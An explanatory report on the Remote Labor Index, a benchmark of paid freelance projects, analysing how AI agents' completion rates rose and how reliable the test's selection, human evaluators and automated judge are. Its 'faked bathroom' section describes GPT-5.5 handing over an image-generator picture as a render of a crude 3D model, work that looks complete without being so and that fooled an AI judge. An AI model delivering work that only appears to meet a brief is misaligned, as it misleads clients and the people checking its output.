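# How often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects, and how the rate has changed

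## What does it mean for an AI to complete a freelance job?

Freelance platforms are websites where clients hire independent workers for single jobs, such as drawing a floor plan, mixing a soundtrack or building a web page. Since 2025, researchers have given AI systems jobs like these and counted how often the finished work is as good as what a paid professional delivered. The main test is the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a set of 240 freelance projects published in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 2.5%, or about 6 projects. The best score rose to 15.8% (about 38 projects) in mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and to 41.3% (about 99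 projects) in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

The meaning of a completion rate depends on what counts as a job and what counts as finishing it. The freelance platforms' working rules are a good place to start.

### How a job runs on a freelance platform

Most of the RLI's projects come from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for work that people can do at a computer. A client posts a job, which Upwork advises should describe the goal, scope, deadline, budget, required skills and what success would look like. Freelancers reply with proposals. The client reads their portfolios and reviews, may interview a few of them, and usually hires someone within three days. The contract is hourly if the scope may change and fixed-price if both sides know in advance what the freelancer will hand over.

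Fixed-price jobs are the closest match to what the RLI measures, because they end in a handover. The client pays the money into escrow, and the platform holds it until the client approves the work. According to Upwork's *Review and pay for fixed-price contracts and milestones*, the client has 14 days to accept what the freelancer submits, pay more or less than the agreed sum, or request changes, and each resubmission starts a new 14-day period. If the client does nothing, Upwork releases the money automatically. A client can also ask for a refund, which the freelancer has seven days to dispute, according to Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work*. Acceptance is therefore a fairly rough sign of satisfaction, because the client may have liked the work or just been too busy to review it. Still, it means that someone with money at stake let the payment go through,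 which isn't the case in most tests of AI.

The *brief* is the client's written description of the work. *Input files* are whatever the client supplies with it, such as photographs, measurements or a voice recording. The *deliverable* is the set of files that the worker hands over as the finished job. Each RLI project contains a brief, any input files and the professional's deliverable. People judge the AI's work against the professional's version, which is called the *reference deliverable*. For most projects, the professionals also reported their price and hours, with medians of $200 and 11.5 hours.

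The test covers only the middle of the process. An AI system does not have to win the job with a proposal, and it cannot ask the client to explain unclear instructions. It also cannot revise its work after the client has seen it, whereas a professional's reference deliverable may have gone through a revision or two at the client's request.

### Models, agents and scaffolds

A language model, such as those in Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT series, takes in text and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a spreadsheet or save a video on its own. To do that, it needs a *scaffold*, the software that gives the model tools, instructions and memory and runs it step by step. The model writes an action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The scaffold carries out the command and returns the result to the model, which then writes its next action. A model that works through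 many such steps with tools is an *agent*.

In the 2025 tests, Mazeika and colleagues ran some models in a scaffold that Scale AI built. It gave the model a remote Linux computer with a mouse, keyboard, screenshots, file editor and command line, and by default ended a session after an hour. Models that could not operate a desktop ran in OpenHands, a scaffold that works through the command line, and could use separate programs to generate images, speech and video. Two of the agents, Manus and ChatGPT agent, were finished products with their own scaffolds.

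By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety had changed most of this. It ran Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in the coding scaffolds that those companies sell to programmers, on a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, for up to 24 hours per project. Another agent acted as a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The *setup* is everything in a test run except the model (scaffold, tools, time limit, budget, effort setting). Each score therefore measures a model in a particular setup, even when a headline names only the model.

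A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets researchers compare agents. When the tasks are jobs, the natural score is a *completion rate*, the share of jobs an agent finishes to the test's standard. The RLI's version is the *automation rate*, the share of projects where judges find the AI's deliverable at least as good as the professional's.

### One project from brief to verdict

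One project that Mazeika and colleagues print in full is an interactive dashboard for the World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by how happy their people are. The client wanted a web page where visitors could explore why some countries score higher than others. It had to show a world map with each country shaded by its score, and display the country's name and exact value when a visitor pointed at or clicked on it. The client also wanted a second chart, beside or below the map, showing the components of the score. Choosing a country on the map had to highlight it in the chart. The design had to be easy to use and fit the theme of happiness. The only input file was a spreadsheet from the 2021 report, and the freelancer could not take scores from any other source. The freelancer had to deliver a complete package of web files that would run by itself.

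An agent receives this brief, the spreadsheet, and a short standing instruction to create only the deliverables described, ask no questions, and put the results in a given place. It also gets a list of the file types that the judges' viewing software can open. The agent then has to work without help to make sense of the spreadsheet, match its country names to shapes on a map, write the code for both charts and the link between them, and notice if something looks wrong. In the 2025 runs, producing a deliverable cost $2.34 on average.

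Trained human evaluators then read the brief and compare the AI's dashboard with the professional's, as a reasonable client would. Each evaluator judges whether the AI's work is unacceptable as the commissioned job, acceptable and as good as the professional's at satisfying the brief, or acceptable and better. The majority verdict among three evaluators decides the result. The automation rate gives no partial credit, so a dashboard with one serious fault counts the same as no submission at all.

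The Washington Post (2026) examined AI systems' attempts at this brief. The dashboards looked adequate at first glance, but some countries had no data for no apparent reason, text overlapped, and legends had the wrong colours or none. A programmer could probably fix these faults quickly, but a client who published the page as delivered would misinform its readers. Even so, this type of work was among the easier in the test. Mazeika and colleagues show a web visualisation by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the evaluators accepted, and they considered simple visualisations that need only code to be well within the abilities of agents in 2025. They also noted that such work is a small share of what freelancers do.

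Other briefs leave much more room for error. For "Mega Merge", a web game about combining falling objects into bigger ones, the client specified how objects should bounce, where the score should appear, different sounds for dropping and merging, relaxing background music, controls for both phones and desktops, and a total size under 5 megabytes. Each requirement is modest, but the agent has to meet all the important ones in one piece of work. The Washington Post describes a web game from the test that Claude Sonnet produced for less than $30, where a person had charged $1,485. The best AI version was playable, which the newspaper called impressive, but that version ignored the instruction to give the game a brewing theme.

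### Why researchers turned to freelance work

For years, researchers usually measured models with exams such as Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many disciplines. An exam question includes all the information the model needs and has an answer that a grader can check, and the task ends when the model replies. Tests of agents went further by having them write software or operate a browser, but most covered one narrow skill at a time. Mazeika and colleagues built the RLI because scores on both kinds of test were rising quickly, but it was still unclear what paid work the models could do.

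The gap is still visible in the table that Anthropic published in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam and 20.8% on the RLI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher on the exam, at 65.6%, but slightly lower on the RLI, at 17.9%. The RLI difference is only about seven projects and may be chance. But nobody could have predicted from the exam scores that both models would complete about a fifth of the projects. Even Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% on the RLI, did far better on the exam, at 74.2%.

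Scale AI says it chose freelance projects because each one is self-contained and comes with a clear brief, a price and a deliverable. An agent can therefore attempt a project without knowing a company's history or colleagues. Because each project has a price, results can be stated in money as well as in percentages. In October 2025, the best agent completed work worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Judges can also compare the agent's work with the professional's deliverable, which in most cases a client had paid for. Upwork's own test of agents similarly used simple fixed-price jobs that clients had already approved and paid for.

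Salaried occupations are harder than freelance work to divide into testable tasks. O\*NET, a widely used database of American occupations, lists activities as general as "Retrieve information from electronic sources." An agent can do this without producing anything an employer would pay for. Mazeika and colleagues found Upwork's categories, such as video and animation or building and landscape architecture, much better suited to sorting finished pieces of work.

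Economists had studied freelancers earlier, for a different reason. In WashU Olin's *Study* (2023), Xiang Hui and Oren Reshef explain that they chose Upwork because clients can shift short-term work to AI faster than employers can replace staff, so any effect of a new AI tool should appear there first. They examined what happens to freelancers' work and income after AI tools arrive, not what an agent can do alone.

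A job that fits into a brief and a folder of files is, for that reason, unlike much office work. Mazeika and colleagues concede that an agent with a perfect score could still do worse than people at work that involves dealing with clients or belonging to a team. Epoch AI is more sceptical about the whole approach. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), it considers complex benchmarks a fundamentally flawed way to anticipate when AI will be able to do people's jobs, and it applies this criticism to GDPval, an OpenAI test that experts built with great care from realistic work tasks. The objection is strong against reading 41.3% as a forecast for employment, but weaker against using it more narrowly, as a record of the finished work an agent can produce from a written brief.

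### Completing, assisting and replacing

An agent completes a job when it produces an acceptable deliverable from the brief without human help. The RLI measures only this. Scale AI asks whether the AI can "be the freelancer" rather than help with parts of a project.

Assistance is much more common, and a completion rate is a poor measure of it. A web developer who gets the faulty happiness dashboard from an agent may need an hour to correct the legends and add the missing countries, and could save most of a working day, even though the same dashboard would count as a failure on the RLI. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World’s Work Marketplace* classes 71% of freelancers' use of AI as support for their own work and 29% as automation. Upwork earns its fees from human freelancers, so it has some interest in presenting AI as support, but the RLI results don't contradict its figures.

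Whether an AI has completed a job depends on the standard of quality as well as the amount of help it gets. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at MIT tried 41 models on more than 11,000 mostly text-based tasks and had people with experience in each field judge the results. Among other things, the researchers wanted to know how often a manager would accept the output without edits. The models usually met minimum requirements but struggled to produce good work unless a person refined it. An agent can therefore pass a test that requires only barely sufficient work on a short task and still fail the RLI, which compares its work with a professional's whole project.

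Clients and employers decide whether AI replaces workers, and they may keep people for jobs AI can complete or replace them before it can. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives several reasons why an occupation can survive even when AI can do many of its tasks. Customers may want to deal with a person, an institution may need someone to hold accountable, or lower prices may raise demand so much that employment grows. OpenAI sells the technology, but these arguments are familiar in economics. Freelancing can also survive because much of it consists of finding clients, working out what they want and revising the result, none of which the RLI tests.

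People can also lose work to AI that completes no projects on its own. The Washington Post notes that a company may decide it needs fewer employees if each one gets more done with a chatbot's help. The Center for AI Safety's *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* reports that companies attributed more than 100,000 job cuts to AI in the first half of 2026, when the best agent on the RLI still failed more than four projects in five. That count relies on the companies' own explanations for their layoffs. Even if those explanations are accurate, the count doesn't separate jobs that agents took over entirely from jobs cut because AI made the remaining staff faster.

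### What can make the rate rise

Even as a measure of completion alone, the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% could have several causes. Chance can account for some of the difference between two scores, especially low ones, since each project is worth 0.4 percentage points and the early leaders were one or two projects apart. A better setup can raise a model's score without any improvement in the model. One unusually strong model can raise the highest score while the rest stay well behind. In Anthropic's table, the three other models with an RLI result all scored between about 18% and 21%. Models from many developers may also be getting better at this work together. Several of these causes can operate at once. When Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, the model, scaffold, time limit and budget had all changed since the runs of October 2025.

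## How were the test projects chosen, and what was left out?

The 240 projects have stayed the same since October 2025, while the models and setups have changed. The same agent would score differently on a test with more logo design and less 3D animation. The researchers who built the RLI made many choices about which kinds of projects to include, some for practical reasons and one because of what AI could already do.

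### From 64 categories to 240 projects

Upwork sorts its jobs into 64 categories under 12 broad headings, such as legal work, writing, and engineering and architecture. Mazeika and colleagues started from this list and removed the categories that did not suit a standardised test. The work had to be remote, and one freelancer had to be able to finish it without talking to the client. Most jobs in the category had to be projects with a clear end, since an open-ended contractor role has no final deliverable. Evaluators also had to be able to judge the result in a web-based viewer.

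These rules removed about a third of the categories. The exact number is uncertain, but it doesn't affect the scores. Mazeika and colleagues give 43 eligible categories in their main text and 45 in an appendix. The same appendix names 18 excluded categories, which would leave 46. They may also have dropped finance and tax law, which would bring the total to 45 and fit their remark that they excluded most legal categories.

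The researchers then posted a job on Upwork for each eligible category and hired freelancers to supply samples of their past work. They recruited 358 people, who had on average completed 89 jobs and worked 2,341 hours on the platform, and collected 550 projects from them. They paid between $15 and $200 per project, with an average of $41, but these prices were for copies of existing files and don't show what the work originally cost. Freelancers had to confirm that they had the right to sell each piece, which probably excluded much confidential work. If freelancers mostly offered work they were proud of, the AI is also held to a higher standard than it would be on an average Upwork job.

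Freelance platforms supplied 207 projects. Another 7 came from freelancers working outside Upwork's categories or on special commissions, and 33 came from people whose work the researchers had found elsewhere online. These figures add up to 247, so they may predate the last round of removals.

Fewer than half of the 550 projects remained after cleaning. The researchers checked that each brief and its input files contained everything needed for the job, and asked the freelancers for missing material or sharper images. They organized every brief under the same three headings (the work, the material provided and the deliverables) and stayed close to the client's wording. To protect clients, they blurred faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones. They converted files that the viewer could not open, and confirmed that a reasonable client would accept the professional's deliverable.

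Cleaning the projects probably raises scores in some ways and lowers them in others. Real briefs are often vague or incomplete, a common cause of failure that agents avoid when they get complete ones. But removing projects with poor professional work also removes some that the AI could have matched easily.

The final set covers 23 categories, so around 20 eligible ones have no project in it. The RLI has no projects in accounting and bookkeeping or in virtual assistance, although neither was on the list of exclusions. Accounting and bookkeeping made up 3.8% of job posts on Upwork in the first half of 2026, and virtual assistance 3.2%, according to *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and Upwork.

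### How long the projects took and what they cost

The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large ones raise the means to 28.9 hours and $632.60. The longest took 450 hours and the most expensive cost $22,500.

The prices and completion times are fairly rough. The professionals reported them from memory or their own records, often in round numbers, and the researchers took the midpoint when someone gave a range. A price may be what a client paid or what the professional thought would be fair for redoing the work from scratch. About 5% of projects have no price and 16% have no completion time. The researchers kept these projects in the test but left them out of calculations that need the missing figure, so the total value of $143,991 covers about 228 of the 240 projects.

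To check whether the projects were a realistic length, Mazeika and colleagues randomly sampled 60 Upwork freelancers and looked at 275 jobs they had completed. The average completion time matched the RLI's, whereas the projects in earlier tests took less than half as long. This is reasonable evidence that the RLI's projects aren't unusually small. The Upwork average is less precise than you might expect from 275 jobs, because several came from each freelancer and a few very long jobs can move an average a lot.

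The check also relied on the hours worked on each job, which is a more natural measure for hourly contracts than for fixed-price ones. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) found that 61% of 2.26 million Upwork contracts were fixed-price. If the 275 jobs were mostly hourly, the check provides little evidence about the contracts that most resemble RLI projects.

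Matching the length of real projects may matter less than matching the kind of work. The Center for AI Safety found in mid-2026 that agents' success on the RLI did not fall as the human completion time rose. A test with the same job lengths as Upwork could still give a misleading rate if it had the wrong mix of work.

### Which way the exclusions push the score

The table below lists the main exclusions, the reasons Mazeika and colleagues gave for them, and how each probably affects the automation rate compared with a test that included the missing work. The effects are judgements, since nobody has run the same agents on the excluded work under RLI conditions.

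| Work left out | Reason | Likely effect on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Content, business and marketing writing | AI could already complete many such projects | Lowers it |
| Mobile and desktop apps | Hard to open in a web-based viewer | Probably lowers it |
| Most legal work | Sensitive personal information | Unclear |
| Digital marketing, such as improving a site's search ranking | Results take time to appear | Unclear |
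| Software testing | Often needs access to a client's live website | Unclear |
| Coaching, tutoring and customer service | Needs contact with clients | Probably raises it |
| Project management | Needs a team | Probably raises it |
| Photography and other physical work | Needs someone on site | Raises it |

Including physical work would add guaranteed failures, because an agent that only controls a computer cannot, for example, photograph a house. Work with clients and teams would probably add failures too, although some customer service consists of written questions that a language model can answer well. Including apps might raise the completion rate, because agents are relatively good at writing code, but a mobile app also has to work properly on a phone, and an agent can have trouble noticing faults there.

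Writing is the only category that the researchers excluded partly for being too easy. They reasoned that content-writing projects "would not provide much information". This makes sense for a benchmark, since a project that every agent completes cannot show which agent is better, but less sense for an estimate of how much freelance work AI can do, because easy jobs are part of that work. Mazeika and colleagues say they applied this rule only to whole categories and never removed a single project from another category because a model had solved it. Some writing therefore remains in the test, for instance in projects that end with a report.

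Including one easy category of projects can make the completion rate appear to grow much less. Suppose the researchers had added 30 writing projects and the best agent in each year had completed 27 of them. In October 2025 the best agent would have completed 33 of 270 projects, or 12.2% instead of 2.5%. In November 2026 it would have completed 126 of 270, or 46.7% instead of 41.3%. With the same agents, the rate would have risen roughly fourfold instead of more than sixteenfold. The rise in percentage points would have differed much less, at 34 with the writing projects and 39 without them.

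If the new category makes up a share *w* of the enlarged test, and the agent completes a share *s* of the projects in that category, then the old rate *r* becomes the weighted average (1 − *w*)*r* + *ws*. An easy category therefore raises a low rate more than a high one, and the increase grows with the category's share of the test.

Thirty writing projects would be far too many to match writing's share of job posts on Upwork. Chin and colleagues report that content writing made up 1.27% of posts in the first half of 2026, and professional and business writing 0.41%, so four projects would give the two categories about the right weight. An agent that completed all four would score 4.1% instead of 2.5% in October 2025, and 42.2% instead of 41.3% in November 2026. Leaving out writing therefore noticeably lowered the first scores but has little effect on the latest one. Writing may have such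 a small share partly because clients now use AI for it. Chin and colleagues found that posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall between early 2023 and early 2025.

The exclusion of larger categories is more troubling. Software testing (8.70% of posts), digital marketing (8.51%) and mobile development (7.81%) together make up a quarter of Upwork's job posts. Giving them the same share of the RLI would take 80 extra projects. The best agent of November 2026 would then score 30.9% if it failed all 80 and 55.9% if it completed them all. The true figure is presumably somewhere in between, but the RLI provides no way to estimate it.

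The projects that remain don't follow Upwork's mix either. The seven largest categories in the RLI include graphic design, and video and animation, which each account for about a tenth of Upwork's posts. But they also include 3D modelling and computer-aided design (CAD), which accounts for only 1.34%. In a comparison by Mazeika and colleagues, the RLI looks close to Upwork's mix of software, research and writing, and everything else. However, they estimated Upwork's mix by having a language model classify the names of the 64 categories, which counts a tiny category as much as a huge one. They acknowledge that actual jobs lean more towards software.

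The RLI includes a lot of design, audio and architecture, partly in reaction to earlier tests. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with employment and pay across 1,016 American occupations. They found that the benchmarks concentrated on programming much more than human work does. The RLI's wider mix gives a broader view of what agents can do, but the 41.3% figure is not an estimate of the share of Upwork jobs that an agent could take over.

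### What a fixed and mostly private set can do

The researchers have published 10 of the 240 projects, along with the code for the viewer that evaluators use. They keep the other 230 private, mainly to avoid *contamination*. Developers train models on huge amounts of text and files from the internet, and a model trained on a project and its finished deliverable may reproduce that deliverable without being able to do similar work for a new client.

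None of the RLI's project descriptions can be found by searching the web. Parts of some professional deliverables are online, mainly from projects sourced outside the freelance platforms, so the researchers block agents from visiting a list of websites. These precautions are sensible, but they cannot rule out every leak. Freelancers still have their original files and may publish them in a portfolio. Testing a commercial model also usually means sending the briefs to its developer's servers, so keeping them private depends partly on developers not using them for training.

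Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, says that all official scores use only the 230 private projects, but the published scores appear to include the 10 public projects as well. For example, Claude Opus 4.8's score of 8.33% matches 20 projects out of 240, while no whole number of projects out of 230 gives that figure. If the public projects do count, they could add at most 4.2 percentage points to a score. That is too little to explain the rise to 41.3%, but it is more than any agent's total score in October 2025.

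Keeping the projects fixed also makes scores from different dates easier to compare, because a newer model can't score higher by receiving easier briefs. For Upwork's own benchmark, *UpBench*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) chose 322 simple fixed-price jobs, including writing, and plan instead to replace tasks regularly to keep up with the market. A higher score on a later version could then come from a better agent or easier jobs, unless someone also runs the older agents on the new jobs.

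A fixed set of projects becomes dated. Most RLI projects with known dates were completed in the five years before the test came out, and the researchers did not adjust their prices for inflation. The mix of freelance work also changes. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, mobile development's share of Upwork job posts rose by 2.27 percentage points, while web development's fell by 1.98. Chin and colleagues also found that clients requesting AI-related work increasingly combine tasks they rarely requested together before, such as generating video with AI and then editing it. A set of older projects will contain few jobs like that. The professionals' reference deliverables are just as old, and a client in 2026 may expect more from a freelancer with AI tools than those deliverables provide.

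A private set is also hard for outsiders to check. Scale AI runs the evaluations, and developers have to contact it to get a score. Epoch AI, which tracks results on many benchmarks, copies its RLI figures from the leaderboards of the two organisations that made the test. Outside researchers can try the viewer and the judging method on the 10 public projects, but each project changes the score by 10 percentage points, so even a careful attempt could not confirm or refute a score of 41.3%.

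## Who decides that a project has been completed, and how reliable is the verdict?

On Upwork, the client decides whether a job is finished. The RLI has no clients, so evaluators working for Scale AI decide instead. Mazeika and colleagues describe them as a mix of trained workers and subject experts. These evaluators lose nothing if they accept bad work, so the RLI's scores depend on how well they can put themselves in a client's position.

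### The reasonable client

Evaluators must judge as a reasonable client would, not by their own taste, and justify each verdict in writing. Their three-point scale is slightly more lenient than the phrase "at least as good as the professional's" suggests. Work fails if it satisfies the brief less well than the professional's or is of *significantly* lower quality, so work that meets the brief but looks a little less polished presumably passes.

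Evaluators also allow for what Mazeika and colleagues call a "zone of acceptable error". If the professional's version has minor flaws or lacks something unimportant, the evaluator must forgive similar omissions in the AI's version. This seems fair, since clients accepted most of the professional work with those flaws.

An evaluator who finds a flaw that makes the deliverable unusable fails the project without checking further. Training videos and documents warn evaluators about faults common in AI work, such as pixel images when the client asked for resizable vector graphics, nonsense text inside pictures, or an object that changes shape from one file to the next. Evaluators therefore know which deliverable came from the AI, and the training may make them look harder for its faults than a client would. It may also help them catch problems that a client would discover only later. Mazeika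 and colleagues report no trial that hid which deliverable was the AI's, so it is hard to tell which effect is larger.

Three evaluators judge each project independently. (An appendix gives the number as two or three, but this doesn't affect whether a project passes, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree.) A verdict took 11.4 minutes on average, with a soft limit of 20. That is short for a project that typically took a professional 11.5 hours, but the AI's mistakes in 2025 were often obvious. Three verdicts on each of 240 projects add up to about 137 hours of work per agent tested.

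In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) doubted that telling evaluators to think like a client is enough to stop them from judging by surface appearance. The criticism is a little harsh, because the evaluators' training covers more than that instruction. But nobody has run the obvious test of comparing the evaluators' verdicts with those of the people who originally paid for the work.

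The verdict probably also depends on whom the evaluator imagines receiving the work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One of the six, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% on the RLI. The tasks differed from the RLI's, so the standard can't explain the whole gap, but an employer who has to rely on the work may well be harder to satisfy than a client buying a single logo.

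### Why evaluators don't use a checklist

Many tests of AI use a *rubric*, a list of specific requirements that a grader checks off. Mazeika and colleagues tried writing one for each project but gave up, because a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The problem was worst in design work.

For example, the client for one of their projects wanted two playful Halloween advertisements for Facebook that used the supplied recipe photographs and displayed a slogan, a discount and a coupon code. A rubric can check that the photographs and all three pieces of text are there. It is much harder to write a rubric item that separates an advertisement a business would publish from one that looks like a school poster.

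However, it is harder to tell what evaluators disagree about when they judge a whole project rather than a rubric item, because they may have noticed different faults or weighed the same fault differently. The written justifications help, but the test still relies heavily on evaluators sharing a sense of what is good enough, and the main evidence that they do is a single agreement figure.

### What 94.4% agreement means

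Mazeika and colleagues revised their instructions and checked evaluators' work until agreement on a random subset of projects reached at least 85%. With the final instructions, agreement was 94.4%, which they call high reliability.

The figure is much less impressive when nearly every verdict is a fail. In the 2025 tests, the six agents completed fewer than 2% of projects on average, so an evaluator who failed every project without checking the work would have matched the final verdict about 98% of the time.

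If two evaluators each accepted 3% of deliverables at random, they would still agree 94.2% of the time. They would both accept a deliverable with probability 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009 and both reject it with probability 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.9409, for a total of 0.9418.

Statisticians correct for this with *Cohen's kappa*, which measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance two people achieved:

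κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means two raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives an example in which two people each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90 of them. Chance would produce 82 agreements, so they agreed on 8 more out of a possible 18, and kappa is only 0.44.

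The RLI's kappa depends on how often individual evaluators accepted a deliverable, a rate that Mazeika and colleagues do not publish. The table gives the kappa for several possible rates, assuming that the 94.4% is how often pairs of evaluators agreed when choosing between pass and fail.

| Share of deliverables each evaluator accepts | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa if actual agreement is 94.4% |
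|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94.2% | 0.04 |
| 4% | 92.3% | 0.27 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 |

Evaluators must have accepted at least 2.8% of deliverables on average, because they disagreed in 5.6% of pairs and every disagreement includes one acceptance. If the acceptance rate was at that minimum, they agreed almost no more than they would have by chance. If it was one or two percentage points higher, their agreement beyond chance would be moderate.

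The 5.6% disagreement rate among pairs of evaluators also gives a rough idea of how many votes were split. When one evaluator disagrees with the other two, two of the three pairs disagree, so the rate implies a split vote on about 8.4% of projects, or 20 per agent. The best agent completed 6 projects. At least 14 of its 20 or so split votes must therefore have ended in failure, most likely because one evaluator would have accepted the work and the other two would not. These borderline failures outnumber its successes, so a slightly more generous panel could have given it a noticeably higher score.

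None of this shows that the evaluators were guessing. When they compared two AI deliverables with each other, they agreed 56.9% of the time, against 33% by chance. Kappa is also known to be low when one answer is rare, even if people mostly agree. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), people answered "yes" to one question in only 11.8% of cases, and their kappa was 0.41. Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each answer is, was 0.85 for the same answers. The 94.4% figure is therefore very weak evidence about the evaluators' skill in either direction. It would be more useful to know how many of the accepted projects all three evaluators accepted.

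Measuring agreement again would be far more informative now. If evaluators accept 41.3% of an agent's deliverables, they would agree only about 52% of the time by chance, so 94.4% agreement would be excellent. But in July 2026 Scale AI was still quoting the 2025 agreement figure, alongside scores several times higher than those at the time it was measured. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI deliverables became more complex, and suggested using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

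### Projects wrongly accepted and wrongly failed

Evaluators can agree and still be wrong, so Mazeika and colleagues also rechecked every deliverable that evaluators had rated as good as or better than the professional's. This was manageable in 2025, when the six agents had about 25 successes in total.

It made sense to check the successes first, because when almost all the work is bad, wrongly accepting even a small share of it can greatly inflate the score. If evaluators had mistakenly accepted 2% of the best agent's 234 failures, its count of completed projects would have risen from 6 to about 11. Mazeika and colleagues do not report how many verdicts their audit overturned, so outsiders don't know how often the evaluators made this mistake before the audit.

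To check the failures, two of the paper's authors picked 50 projects at random, judged one AI deliverable from each, and found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of finding no errors in 50 checks is (1 − *q*)^50, which falls to 5% when *q* is 5.8%. The check therefore rules out error rates above 5.8% with 95% confidence, but the true rate could be anywhere below that.

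If the error rate were at its upper limit of 5.8%, about 14 of the best agent's projects would have been wrongly failed. Counting them as completed would raise its total from 6 to 20 and its automation rate from 2.5% to 8.3%. There's no reason to think the error was anywhere near this large, and the evaluators' frequent references to broken and incomplete files suggest it was small, but the check was too small to confirm this. Lowering the limit to 1% would have required about 300 checks without an error.

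It is unclear whether the audits continued as the number of successes grew. By mid-2026 the three newest models had 73 successes between them, and Claude Fable 5.2 alone had about 99 in November. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published the mid-2026 scores without mentioning an audit or a new error rate. Brand and Burnham had already pointed out in February 2026 that nobody had stated how many people judged each project after the original tests.

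Wrong acceptances are probably the bigger worry now. An evaluator can spot a corrupt file in seconds, but one wrong measurement in a floor plan takes much longer to find. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluation times to rise as agents improved. If evaluators still aim to finish in 20 minutes, they will miss more faults.

Ordinary human error can't explain most of the recent rise. If a quarter of Fable 5.2's 99 accepted projects were really failures, it would still score about 31%. Its score would fall to the 15.8% that Fable 5 reached in mid-2026 only if 61 of the 99 verdicts were wrong.

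All this assumes that people judged the work. Anthropic does not name the judges of the 41.3% result on its product page, and refers readers to the model's system card, a technical document published with each model, for its methods. The page marks a robotics result as run internally but not the RLI result, which is weak evidence that the RLI's usual evaluators ran the RLI test. This matters because a 2026 experiment showed how much a score can change when software does the judging.

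### An automated judge that was too generous

The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent running on a frontier model, to see whether it could replace the human evaluators. The judge opened the AI's and the professional's deliverables in real applications, inspected them as a client might, and decided whether the client would accept the AI's work.

The researchers first tuned the judge on four older agents: Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of these agents' deliverables, or about 32 out of 960. The researchers adjusted one threshold, the same for every project, until the judge also accepted about 3%. This made the totals match but did not guarantee that the judge and the evaluators had accepted the same deliverables.

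They then applied the judge to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, two newer models that had played no part in the tuning.

| Agent | Human evaluators | Automated judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four older agents, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% | about 1× |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (about 43) | about 2.9× |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (about 45) | about 2.3× |

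Human evaluators rejected at least 28 of the 43 GPT-5.5 projects that the judge accepted, and at least 25 of the 45 for Opus 4.8. These minimums assume that the judge accepted every project the evaluators did. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates. The judge also overstated progress, finding that the newer models completed about six times as many projects as the older ones, while the human evaluators found that they completed about two to two and a half times as many.

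The automated judge did much better at ranking the models. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with the human one, where 1 would mean an identical order. The Center for AI Safety concludes that an automated judge can track relative progress but cannot measure how much work agents complete. That seems right, though the experiment covered only a handful of models and the judge narrowed the gap between the best two. People put Opus 4.8 five projects ahead of GPT-5.5, while the judge put it only about two ahead.

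If an automated judge with the same bias had produced the 41.3%, human judges would have put the rate between 14% and 18%, and the large jump in November 2026 would disappear. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the possibility is a good reason for developers to state who judged their results when they publish an RLI score.

### The faked bathroom

The Center for AI Safety uses one of GPT-5.5's deliverables to explain the judge's mistakes. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements of an apartment, and wanted new furniture layouts and a redesigned bathroom. The brief asked for renders (realistic pictures) of the bathroom and the 3D model. A designer normally builds the 3D model first and uses software to produce the renders from it, so both show the same room.

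GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the picture came from an image generator. The 3D model delivered with it was a crude, misshapen block without surface materials. A client who saw only the picture might be delighted, and would discover the problem only on opening the model to move the sink or check whether the shower would fit.

To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, turn the model around and compare it with the picture. Agents are weakest at these computer skills, so an automated judge tends to miss the same errors as the agent whose work it grades. This would also explain why the judge did worse on newer models. Older agents' work often looked bad straight away, while newer agents' work more often looks good until someone inspects it.

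The explanation is plausible, but one example can't prove it, and the Center for AI Safety doesn't report which kinds of projects the judge got wrong. The change of setup may also have contributed, since the newer models had already revised their work to satisfy an AI critic, which the older agents probably did not have. If the critic and the judge miss the same faults, those revisions would raise the judge's score more than the human evaluators' score.

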